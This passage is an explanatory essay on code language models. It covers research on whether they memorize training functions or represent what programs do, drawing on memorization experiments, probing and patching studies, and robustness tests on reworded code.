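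If a system labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it, but only 10% of the time without it, the system has memorized the label, and its memorization score is the difference, 0.85. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the same idea to text and suggested that in more capable models, one document might strongly influence predictions about another with the same meaning but entirely different wording.

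Applying the definition exactly would mean retraining a large model for every function tested, so Meeus and colleagues used a substitute that required less computation. Their method relied on OLMo-3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, whose developers published its training data and copies of the model saved at different stages. Meeus and colleagues used one copy that had finished only its initial training and another that had also gone through a second stage of 100 billion tokens, which included the code they wanted to test.

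The team sampled functions of 10 to 50 lines from this second stage, in Python, C, Java, Rust and Go. They told another language model to pick out functions with distinctive logic, such as a company's pricing formula, and to reject textbook algorithms, competition puzzles and coursework. Between 7 and 10% passed, and the team tested up to 5,000 from each collection. Both copies of OLMo received the first line of a function, which gives its name and inputs, and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. The models then wrote the rest of the function by greedy decoding.

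A function counted as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

- The exposed model's version behaved like the training function, with a functional similarity of at least 0.8.
- The two versions shared little text, with a score below 0.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap in runs of one to four tokens.
- The unexposed model's version had a functional similarity below 0.8.

Functional similarity is the share of test inputs on which two programs produce the same result:

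functional similarity = inputs with matching results ÷ valid inputs tested

Real functions are hard to test this way because they often depend on other files, databases or network services. In one Python collection, only 2.2% of the functions gave a usable result when the team ran them alone. That rose to 12.8% when a language model supplied the missing pieces and had one chance to correct them. The team therefore used a coding agent, Claude Code, which could install packages, build stand-ins for missing parts and keep trying. It got usable results for 90.2% of the functions.

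The agent had to find at least eight valid inputs that ran 80% of the function's lines and produced at least two different results. Otherwise two functions could match just because both returned zero every time. Different agents gave similar but not identical scores, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.79, so the pass rate could be inaccurate when only a few functions in a hundred pass.

### A commission table in new code

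One of the Python functions calculates a salesperson's commission. The models received only its first line, which named the function `calculate_commission_rate` and its two inputs, a city and a sales volume. The training version has a table for three Bulgarian cities, with this entry for Varna:

```python
'Varna': [(500, 0.045), (1000, 0.075), (10000, 0.10), (float('inf'), 0.13)]
```

Sales of up to 500 earn 4.5%, sales of up to 1,000 earn 7.5%, and so on. A loop goes through the pairs until it reaches the right threshold. The exposed model's entry for Varna has the same rates without the thresholds:

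```python
'Varna': (0.045, 0.075, 0.10, 0.13)
```

It put the thresholds in a chain of `if` statements instead of a loop. The unexposed model made up flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston.

The exposed model kept the cities, thresholds and rates but reorganised the code around them, and its BLEU score was only 0.26. It also kept a little of the wording, such as the table name `commission_rates`. It left out the training function's checks for unknown cities and negative sales, which probably explains why the two functions gave the same output on only 80% of inputs. A model could not work out a Varna salesperson's commission rate from programming skill alone, so the rates must have come from the training data.

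A C function that identifies the brand of a credit card is a less convincing case. The training version takes the first two digits of the card number and returns `AMEX` for 34 to 37, `MASTERCARD` for 51 to 55, `VISA` for 40 to 49 and `INVALID` for anything else. The exposed model's version used the same brands and much the same prefixes, but its code shared almost no text with the training version (a BLEU score of 0.01). It agreed with the training version on nine inputs out of ten, while the unexposed model's version agreed on none.

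However, these rules are public. Harvard's introductory computing course, CS50, explains them in an exercise called *Credit*, which requires the same four outputs. The training function is very probably a student's answer to that exercise, which the filter should have rejected as coursework.

The student's program also contains a mistake. American Express numbers start with 34 or 37, but the student's range accepts 35 and 36 too. Meeus and colleagues summarise the model's rule as 34 and 37. If the model wrote exactly that, it had learned the published rule rather than this student's version, and a test number starting with 35 or 36 could explain the one disagreement.

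### How often it happened

The percentages vary with the model, the programming language and the collection of code:

| Model | Functionally memorized | Near-verbatim |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B | 1.0–3.4% | 0.3–1.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.7–2.8% | up to half as low again |
| StarCoder-15B and CrystalCoder-7B | 0.3–0.5% | 0.4–0.8% |

The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, so the difference between them suggests that larger models keep more logic, just as they keep more text. StarCoder and CrystalCoder differ from OLMo in too many ways for a fair comparison. They may have scored lower partly because they write fewer working functions.

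Comparing text would have missed 92.2% of the functions that the team flagged by running them. Conversely, 66.9% of the functions flagged for similar text did not behave like the originals. For example, the exposed model copied a function that looks up book ratings on Goodreads almost exactly, but it replaced the secret access key with a variable name, and none of the results matched.

The figures for C suggest that some of the functional matches are due to chance. The exposed model matched the behaviour of 8.1% of the C functions and the unexposed model matched 6.3%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. Yet 3.4% counted as functionally memorized, so the unexposed model must have succeeded where the exposed one failed on at least 1.6% of the functions. Training on a function is unlikely to make a model worse at writing it, but one different token early in a program can change everything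 after it. If such chance differences made the exposed model miss some matches, they probably also produced others, so 1.8% is a more cautious estimate of functional memorization in C than 3.4%.

### Memory or better programming?

The second training stage also made OLMo a better programmer. The exposed model solved 51% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test, while the unexposed model solved 37%. Some of the apparent memorization could therefore be skill. For example, one of the Go examples uses a well-known method called a leaky bucket to limit how many requests a program accepts. The unexposed model got the logic backwards, but a better programmer could have got it right without remembering this function.

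Meeus and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried to reduce it by choosing distinctive functions and leaving out explicit descriptions of what each function should do. This works well for the commission table but less well for the leaky bucket, and the overall percentages include both kinds of case.

The team also searched the second-stage data for near-duplicates of the Python functions it had tested. It counted functions with similar text separately from functions that had similar meaning but different text. These are the average numbers of near-duplicates per function:

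| What the exposed model reproduced | Similar text | Similar meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| The same behaviour in different text | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

In all five languages, repeated text predicted near-verbatim copying, while repeated logic in varied code predicted functional memorization. This makes sense under next-token prediction, because when many programs express one rule in different ways, each makes the rule more probable, but the increase is spread across the different wordings.

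The model also may not be remembering a particular source. The training data included other functions with nearly the same rules as the commission function but different code, so it may have been a common exercise too. Deleting one author's version might not have changed what the model wrote. By Feldman's definition, that version would then have a memorization score near zero, even though the model had learned the rates from the whole group. The team's comparison can't show whether the model relied on one version or the whole group, because the unexposed model saw none of them.

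The percentages apply only to functions that a filter chose for distinctive logic, so multiplying them by the amount of public code would not give a valid total. They also come only from open models, because outsiders need the training data and an earlier copy of the model to run the comparison. Larger commercial models may keep more, judging by the two sizes of OLMo, but their developers train them differently.

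### Why learning may require memorizing rare cases

Many of the most accurate image classifiers fit their training examples almost perfectly, including the oddities. Traditional theory treated such memorisation as a failure to generalise, because a good learner was supposed to find the pattern and ignore the oddities. Feldman explains the classifiers' accuracy by the long tail of rare cases in real data. A collection of bird photographs, for example, contains many pictures of common species in ordinary poses and many unusual combinations that appear only once.

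Suppose a learner has n examples, and only one is of a particular type. Memorizing that example will help if the type makes up about 1 in n of all cases, because it will probably turn up again, but will be nearly useless if the type is far rarer. The learner can't tell which is true from a single example, so to get close to the best possible accuracy it has to memorize examples of both kinds, including many that never prove useful.

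Feldman calculates how much a learner's error rate rises when it fails to fit examples that are the only one of their type. The calculation assumes 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type. With ten possible labels, a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, whose error rate is about 15%.

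The commission rates are an example of how this could apply to code. A model can work out a binary search from general principles and other examples, but it has to memorize the rate for Varna or get it wrong. The same reasoning applies to wording, though. In next-token prediction, every token is in effect a label, so an unusual variable name is as much a rare case as an unusual rule. Feldman's account therefore gives no reason to expect a model to keep only the logic.

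Later research mostly supports the theory. According to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments have confirmed it for images and for language. The language experiments are in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), which describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks. The survey expresses less confidence that related proofs apply to typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them. If that holds for code, a model that had memorized two unusual rules from different programs might be able to write a program that needs both.

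If Feldman is right, preventing memorization should make models less accurate, mainly on rare cases. Feldman cites an experiment in which differentially private training cut accuracy on one set of images from 92.8% to 82.7%. Catal and colleagues found little such loss in their coding models, but they mostly used standard programming problems, which are a poor test of rare knowledge.

### Keeping the rule and losing the wording

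The commission example contradicts the claim that a model keeps patterns of expression instead of ideas. The exposed model kept the rules and wrote new code around them, as programmers do according to the argument. However, it also repeated other functions nearly word for word.

But the example doesn't show that the model learned as a student would. A student who read the function would probably remember that commission depended on the city and the volume of sales, and forget that Varna's lowest rate was 4.5%. The model kept the exact figures. It may also have kept the general idea, but the test can't show whether it did, because the unexposed model could infer that idea from the function's name and inputs.

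Copyright may not protect the rates. Changing a rate changes the program's output, so under Duan's theory the rates are part of the program's operation and anyone may reuse them. Trade-secret law could still protect them. When Altai rewrote its scheduler component, the new version avoided the copyright claim but not the trade-secret claim. Meeus and colleagues worry mainly about confidential code, and they note that developers increasingly train models on users' coding sessions.

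Developers can't rely on removing duplicate text to prevent this, because reworded versions remain. Blocking exact copies afterwards may not be enough either. In an experiment on a small model, *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) found that a weak intervention reduced exact repetition of training text, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning without being exact rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of those outputs could resemble the training text without having been memorized.

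Meeus and colleagues tried to train OLMo to stop reproducing 275 Python functions it had memorized, and every method that worked also made the model somewhat less useful in general. The best results came from training it on a replacement for each function that differed in both text and behaviour. This reduced the memorization while keeping more than 90% of the model's score on a combined measure of coding ability and consistency with its earlier output.

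## Do models represent what a program does?

A model that puts a company's commission rates into new code has kept more than wording, but one example is weak evidence of how models process programs in general. Researchers have examined the numbers inside models as they process code to test whether a model trained to predict the next token can learn only which tokens tend to go together, as many people infer. These experiments mostly use programs in the prompt, so they provide evidence about what a model has learned about code in general, not about what it kept from any one training file.

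### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They define form as anything observable, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They imagine two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies very well, then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help, because it has never been able to connect the words with things.

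Bender and Koller also apply their argument to code. They imagine training a model on all the valid Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They treat the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They argue that the text of the programs contains no information about how to run them, so more text wouldn't help.

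*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, gave this view its nickname. A stochastic parrot stitches together pieces of text from its training data according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". Bender's later post, *Stochastic Parrots*, describes the phrase as one attempt to make vivid what language models do when people use them to produce text. The LWN reader who said Copilot learns only which bits of syntax appear together made much the same claim about code.

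The usual reply is that predicting text well can require more than knowing which tokens go together. Suppose a file contains the binary search function `find`, followed by this test:

```python
assert find([2, 5, 9, 14], 9) == 2
```

To keep its loss low, a model has to give the final `2` a high probability, even though it may never have processed this line before. Over millions of such lines, the most reliable way to predict the ending is to work out what the function returns. Training therefore rewards this method, but gradient descent might still produce a cruder one, such as guessing a small number.

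Bender and Koller anticipated tests like this one. They accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java from tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. They also accept that models learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. Their main argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Many current coding models fall outside it because developers also reward them for passing tests. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes Code World Model, whose developers went further and trained it on line-by-line records of running Python programs, including the values of their variables. The model can reliably predict how a program will run.

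### What assertions can reveal

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a perfect learner could get from assertions like the one above. Their learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context:

answer(e₁, e₂, context) = 1 if e₁ and e₂ have the same value there, and 0 if not

It succeeds if it can turn every expression into a representation that shows, in any context, which expressions are equal.

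This is possible if each expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order. For each expression, it goes down the list, asking whether each string has the same value, and stops at the first one that does. The expressions `2+6` and `4+4` lead to the same string, so the learner knows they are equal without being told what `+` means.

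Most real programs don't meet this condition. In `find`, for example, the value of `mid` changes as the search goes on. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages in which an expression's value depends on context. Each language has a hidden number M, which may be infinite, and its programs check whether some number n is less than M. If the learner has tried every n up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes, M could be 1,001 or infinite. However many questions the learner asks, it will be wrong about some programs in some of the languages.

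The proof shows that a learner can't always work out everything about a language from assertions, however many it sees. This is a weaker objection to coding models than it sounds, because the proof requires the learner to make no mistakes, even about numbers too large for anyone to use. Merrill and colleagues suggest studying a standard that tolerates some errors. They also point out that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M quickly by binary search. A human programmer who had only the assertions would fail for the same reason as the machine.

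*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports experiments in which a suitable network learned to follow a program's changing state through next-token prediction, when the programs contained print statements that revealed intermediate values. Ordinary code reveals much less. When a program branches on a random number or a reply from an outside service, a model can at best estimate how likely each possible state is.

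### Reading a program's state from a model

As a model processes a token, each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a given fact from those numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values come from the model, and the researchers adjust the w values and b to fit known examples. To test whether a model tracks `low` in `find`, they could record the model's hidden states and the true values of `low` for many searches, then train a probe to predict `low` from the hidden states. If the probe predicts `low` accurately on new searches, the hidden states contain information about it.

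A powerful probe, however, might work out what a program does even if the model doesn't represent it. If the hidden state were just a list of the tokens so far, a probe could learn to run the program from that list. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) uses a common check, which is to retrain the probe on shuffled answers. A probe that still did well would be fitting noise. But shuffled answers no longer follow the rules of the programming language, so this check can't detect a probe that has learned those rules.

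*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes an experiment designed to deal with this problem. It used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid with obstacles. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs, each six to ten operations long, using only `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. They ran each program from five random starting grids. Each training text gave the five starting grids and the five resulting grids, followed by the program. The texts never showed a grid partway through a program.

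Jin and Rinard trained a model with 350 million weights from scratch to predict the next token of these texts. To test it, they had it write a program for each of 10,000 new sets of grids. At one point early in training, it wrote nine `pickMarker` operations in a row whatever the grids contained. Halfway through training, only about 10% of its programs were correct. Its programs then became more varied but not much more accurate. In the last quarter of training, its accuracy rose from 25% to 92.4%.

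While the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard ran the same operations and recorded what happened to the robot. They trained probes to predict three facts from the model's hidden state: which way the robot faced, where it was relative to its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The overall score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies. By the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2% and a more powerful two-layer probe scored 82.3%. Over the second half of training, the scores rose along with the share of correct programs.

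To find out whether the probes were doing the work, Jin and Rinard changed what the operations meant and ran the same programs again. In the "flip" version, left and right turns swapped meanings. In the "adversarial" version, all five operations changed, so that `turnRight`, for example, moved the robot forward. New probes then had to predict the robot's new situation from the original hidden states. If those states contained only a list of operations, a probe should have learned one set of meanings as easily as another. These are the scores:

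| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The original meanings were the easiest to read in every case. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model itself represented what the programs did.

The larger gaps are less convincing. Under the adversarial meanings, four of the five operations turn the robot, compared with two originally, so its direction is probably harder to predict whatever the model has learned. The flip version avoids this problem, but its gap is only 1.7 percentage points for the strongest probe. Jin and Rinard reply that a flipped route is often a mirror image of the original. A probe could therefore get most of the flipped answers from a model that represented only the original ones.

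The prompt may also have helped the original probes, because it included the final grids, which fit only the original meanings. Jin and Rinard ran another test with those grids left blank, which was hard because the model had never processed blank grids in training. When they probed for the robot's situation one operation earlier, the adversarial gaps were still 9.1 points for the linear probe and 4.8 for the two-layer probe, but the flip gaps, from the fairer of the two controls, were just 0.7 and 0.1 points.

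There is better evidence that the model wasn't just recalling grids from training. All the training programs had at least six operations, so the training texts never showed where a robot would be after five or fewer. Yet at those early steps the strongest probe got the robot's direction right 87 to 89% of the time. Its accuracy on position fell from 93% after one operation to 63% after eight, as we would expect if the model followed the program and its errors built up.

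The experiment is evidence against Bender and Koller's claim that a learner needs special equipment to interpret examples of inputs and outputs, because this model had no such equipment. It doesn't refute their Java example, in which the learner gets no inputs and outputs. Ordinary code is also much less informative than half a million correct programs with five worked examples each. And because the Karel programs had no variables, loops or conditions, the experiment can't show whether a model would keep track of `low` and `high` in `find`.

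### Changing the state and watching the output

Even a perfect probe may read information that the model never uses. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) explains that recovering an answer from a hidden state doesn't show that the rest of the model can decode it. Similarly, someone could estimate a car's speed from its engine noise, but muffling the noise wouldn't slow the car.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by changing it. In an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and let the model finish. Suppose `low` is 4 in the first run and 6 in the second. If copying a few numbers from the second run into the first makes the model answer as if `low` were 6, those numbers affected the answer and probably represented `low`.

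A good test also includes swaps that should not change the model's answer. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) describes a search for a model's internal verdict on whether a program is correct. Swapping the right part of the hidden state between two programs must reverse the model's answer if their verdicts differ and leave it unchanged if they match.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used interventions to study how a model keeps track of which value belongs to which variable. They trained a model with about 38 million weights on 17-line programs like this shorter one:

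```
m=3
k=m
b=8
q=b
z=q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `z`, which is 8 because `z` copies `q` and `q` copies `b`. The lines about `m` and `k` are distractors. The names are random letters, so they contain no information about the values.

The model first guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to answer with the number on the first or second line. That would be wrong here, but it raised accuracy to 56% because the answer often appeared there in longer chains. Much later the model learned to follow the chain, and its final accuracy on new programs was above 99.9%.

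To see how the model did this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and copied parts of the resulting hidden states into the original run. The answer changed only when they copied at certain layers and positions. In the program above, these would trace the number from `b=8` to `q=b` to `z=q`. The team then swapped only the parts of the hidden state that seemed to encode numbers, and the answer changed as predicted 92% of the time. When they swapped the parts that seemed to encode variable names, it changed as predicted 87% of the time.

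This is much stronger evidence than Jin and Rinard's that a network can learn to represent something a program does. The model in effect stored values under names and looked them up, although nobody had built that ability into it. But it also kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it usually took the number directly from there, and it used the general method only when the shortcut would fail.

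### Evidence from larger models

Jin and Rinard's model and Wu's model did only the tasks their makers set. General-purpose models are harder to study, but researchers have found similar mechanisms in some of them. According to Wu and colleagues, a 2023 study found that LLaMA-13B retrieved variables' values in several arithmetic tasks using just nine attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one other component. Another team found that every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families used matching tags to mark items that belonged together, and that the tags still worked when researchers moved them from one task to another. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes another method, in which a language model passes along a pointer to an item and uses it at the end to retrieve the item.

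In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happened inside models as they translated between programming languages. When they converted the activity of the intermediate layers into tokens, the later intermediate layers gave high probabilities to English words and programming keywords, whichever languages were involved. Neurons that responded to only one of the 11 programming languages tended to be in the top layers, near the output. If a model learned only patterns of text, we might instead expect it to process each programming language separately.

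*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) likewise found that the middle layers represented concepts independently of the programming language. It also found some neurons that specialised in one language, which it checked by switching them off, and others that mattered for writing code in general.

These results suggest that models relate `find` in Python to the same function in Java. But some of the overlap may be in vocabulary, because programming languages share a lot of text, including keywords such as `if`, `while` and `return`. Kargaran and colleagues found that the languages closest to the shared representation tended to have more keywords, which fits this explanation. A model could also have a shared representation of loops without representing a particular algorithm.

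*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for signs that Google's Gemma-2 represents whether code is correct. It used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features detected incorrect code with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best features for confirming that code was correct scored only 0.504. Features found in the base model also worked in the version trained to follow instructions.

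The difference between the two scores may mean that the features respond to signs of trouble in the text rather than to what the program does. Errors often make the text look odd, but there is no comparable sign that a program is correct. A model that represents errors well may still write them. The same paper cites research in which models completing bug-prone code were right only about 12% of the time and reproduced 44% of the historical bugs word for word. Next-token prediction would encourage this, because a model lowers its loss by predicting the bugs in its training files.

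Models can also go by the names in code instead of what the code does. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 short Python functions whose names or comments described them accurately. They made two misleading versions of each, one by changing only the description, for example from "even" to "odd", and the other by changing only the code. They asked four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights to predict what each function would return and to write tests for it.

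All four models often followed the misleading description instead of the code. The researchers kept only functions that misled at least one of the models, so the results exaggerate how often this would happen in ordinary work. When someone asks for tests, it may also be unclear whether the description or the code is wrong. But predicting what a function will return involves no such ambiguity, and a model that relied only on the code would have ignored the description. Programmers also make mistakes because of misleading names.

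Activation patching showed that in the early layers, the conflict affected the models' answers at the words or code the researchers had changed. In the middle layers it did so at a few other tokens, and in the later layers near the end of the prompt. The models evidently used both kinds of information. They are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the models most programmers use.

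*Thinking Machines* (2025) argues that models don't really simulate a program as it runs and instead reconstruct its state from statistical regularities in their training code. The misleading descriptions fit this view, but the contrast between statistics and simulation is less clear than it seems. Wu's model also learned from statistical regularities, and it learned to follow values from one variable to the next. The weakness in the argument from next-token prediction is that how a model learned something doesn't determine what it learned.

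### One concept or many rules of thumb?

A model may represent the right facts without working them out as a person would. Researchers trained a model only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Jin and Rinard describe how changing the model's internal representation of the board led it to choose moves that suited the altered board. A person would use general rules to update the board, but later work found that the model used a large collection of narrow ones. One of them applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 were occupied.

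*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites this and similar findings about larger models. For instance, Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the model has several separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. They compare the result to badly organised software, with slightly different versions of the same logic pasted into many files.

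If this is true of coding models, a model might write correct binary searches for a Python list and a Java array without any shared representation of halving the search range. A programmer who understood binary search would presumably apply the same idea to both.

The direct evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture by calculating the colour at every point. Over many generations, visitors to the website Picbreeder chose the images they liked and so evolved a network that drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures looked identical. But the evolved network used the same internal features for both sides of the face, and changing one of its weights could widen the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and changing a weight just distorted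 the picture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two networks can behave identically in ordinary use and still respond differently to interventions.

A network that draws only one skull has little need to learn about symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a more unified representation. Their evidence about large models is mainly inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It might have learned one general way to add, or enough separate ways to cover both cases.

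Wu's variable-binding model reused part of its method, since one attention head helped with two different steps of the chain, but it also had a separate shortcut for answers on the first line. The shared layers that Kargaran's team and others found suggest that coding models don't process each programming language entirely separately. Researchers could test this for a particular algorithm, such as binary search, by copying the activity that represents halving from a Python program into a Java one. A model with a single concept of binary search should use that activity in the Java program too.

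## Do models still succeed when familiar code is reworded or its rules are changed?

Outsiders can test a model by altering familiar code and checking whether its answers change as they should, even though they can't examine the internal activity of most commercial models. In some tests, researchers reword a program without changing what it does. In others, they keep the text familiar but change the rules, so that the usual answer is wrong.

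Here is the binary search function `find` with its comparisons turned around and its variables renamed after things that have nothing to do with searching:

```python
def find(cache, user):
    total = 0
    path = len(cache) - 1
    while path >= total:
        name = (path + total) // 2
        if user == cache[name]:
            return name
        if user > cache[name]:
            total = name + 1
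        else:
            path = name - 1
    return -1
```

`find([2, 5, 9, 14], 9)` still returns 2. A surface learner, which has learned only how code usually looks, might well get this wrong because little of the usual text is left to recognise. An idea learner, which has learned what code does, would follow the steps and answer 2.

A researcher could instead change the rules by leaving the original `find` as it was and telling the model that this language counts from one, so `items[1]` is the first item. A surface learner would still answer 2. An idea learner would trace the search through the values 2, 5 and 9 and answer 3. It would also work out that the function can no longer find 14, because `high` starts at 3 and the last item is now at position 4. If asked to write a binary search for this language, it would start with `low = 1` and `high = len(items)`.

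A real model can be a mixture of the two. If it answers 99% of questions correctly with the original wording and 90% after rewording, it probably relied partly on the wording, but a pure surface learner should have lost far more. When the rules change, a surface learner would keep giving the answer that used to be right, whereas a confused model would make varied mistakes.

People may also do worse on altered code. Programmers in Soloway and Ehrlich's study had more trouble with programs that disrupted the usual plans, so some drop in performance does not rule out understanding. Few of these studies test people, so it is hard to tell how large a drop is normal for people.

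### Swapped functions and counting from one

In Python, `len` returns the length of a value and `print` displays a value, but a programmer can swap the two names by writing `len, print = print, len`. After that, `len(print(x))` displays the length of `x`, although `print(len(x))` looks right. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) built a test from 1,000 real Python functions by swapping two built-in names that each function used. They compared the probabilities that models gave to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and to a corrected version.

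Every model tested this way, including versions of GPT-3 and Codex, assigned a higher probability to the wrong code every time. In the GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family, the larger models favored it more strongly. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Hardly anyone swaps these names in practice, so a model could assign the usual code a higher probability even if it was able to work out that the code was wrong.

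Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed the chat models both versions, so the models only had to pick the correct one. Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly 10 to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so the models were following the familiar text, as a surface learner would.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) invented ThonPy, a version of Python in which list and string indices start at one. They asked models to write ThonPy programs and to predict the output of others. In the prediction task, they scored only the 113 test cases in which the new rule changed the answer. They also checked whether the models understood the rule by asking simple questions, such as the value of `"qrstu"[4]`, which is `u` in Python and `t` in ThonPy.

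ThonPy was one of 11 tasks with altered rules. Others included adding in base 9 and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 consistently did worse under the altered rules, even though GPT-4 usually passed the checks. When GPT-3.5 wrote code to draw objects, 99% of its programs were valid, but this fell to between 62 and 75% when it had to draw the objects rotated or upside down.

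The models still did better than chance on most of the altered tasks. Those that did well under the normal rules also tended to do well under the new ones, which suggests that some of their skill carried over. Familiarity also mattered, as the models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to the usual base 10. Wu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite.

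They expected people to cope with the altered rules if they had enough time, but did not test this. They also acknowledged that some altered tasks may be inherently harder. For example, a musician asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key may have to recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it.

All the models in both studies are now long out of date.

### Renamed variables and remembered answers

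Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, ran a more recent test with reworded code. They used CRUXEval, a public set of short Python functions, and asked 14 models what each function would return for a given input. They restructured the functions by swapping operands and branches, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, and adding code that did nothing. Separately, they replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant names from 50 popular Python projects. They also tried the original functions with new inputs, and with a prompt that told models to pay attention to data types and possible errors. These are the percentages of correct answers for the three strongest models:

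| Model | Original test | Restructured code | Renamed variables | New inputs | Original code, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97 | 88 | 94 | 97 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 76 | 76 | 80 | 76 |

Google and OpenAI have since released newer models than these. The changes hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro. Renaming lowered the scores of the 11 smaller open models by between 1 and 7 percentage points each. GPT-5.2's score fell by 23 points, which suggests that it relies heavily on variable names.

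But GPT-5.2's score fell just as much when the code and input stayed the same and only the instructions changed. The new instructions did make it predict errors that never happened, but only in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly. Renaming therefore may not have caused the drop, and the original score of 99% may have been too high.

One possible reason is benchmark contamination, which happens when test questions and their answers get into a model's training data. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share m of the published questions, and can work out a share s of the rest. Changing the questions makes its memory useless, so:

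original score = m + (1 − m) × s

score after the change = s

drop = m × (1 − s)

If GPT-5.2 could work out 76% of the answers, it would have to remember about 96% of all the answers to score 99% on the original test. That is nearly the whole test, though the questions are short and have been public since 2024. Alternatively, the team may have run the model differently in the original test without realising it. Spiess and colleagues used default settings and acknowledge that settings can affect the results. They suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be less overfitted, or less closely tied to the details of its training data. Whatever the explanation, GPT-5.2's drop is poor evidence that it depends on variable names to follow a program.

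Contamination also affects other well-known tests. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a study in which some models' accuracy was up to 8% higher on a popular set of mathematics problems than on a new set designed to match it. Contamination makes models look more skilled than they are on the original test, and more dependent on wording when researchers alter the test.

Research on older models also gave mixed results. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites one study in which changes to names, syntax and formatting made models worse at writing code. It cites another in which models trained to fill in missing code could still do so after researchers renamed variables and reordered operands and branches.

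### Real projects

CRUXEval's functions are short and artificial. For *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead collected 744 real projects in Python, C and Java, ran them, and recorded the values of variables along the way. They asked 14 models to predict those values. The code was unaltered, but the models were unlikely to have memorized the values, because most of them exist only while a program runs.

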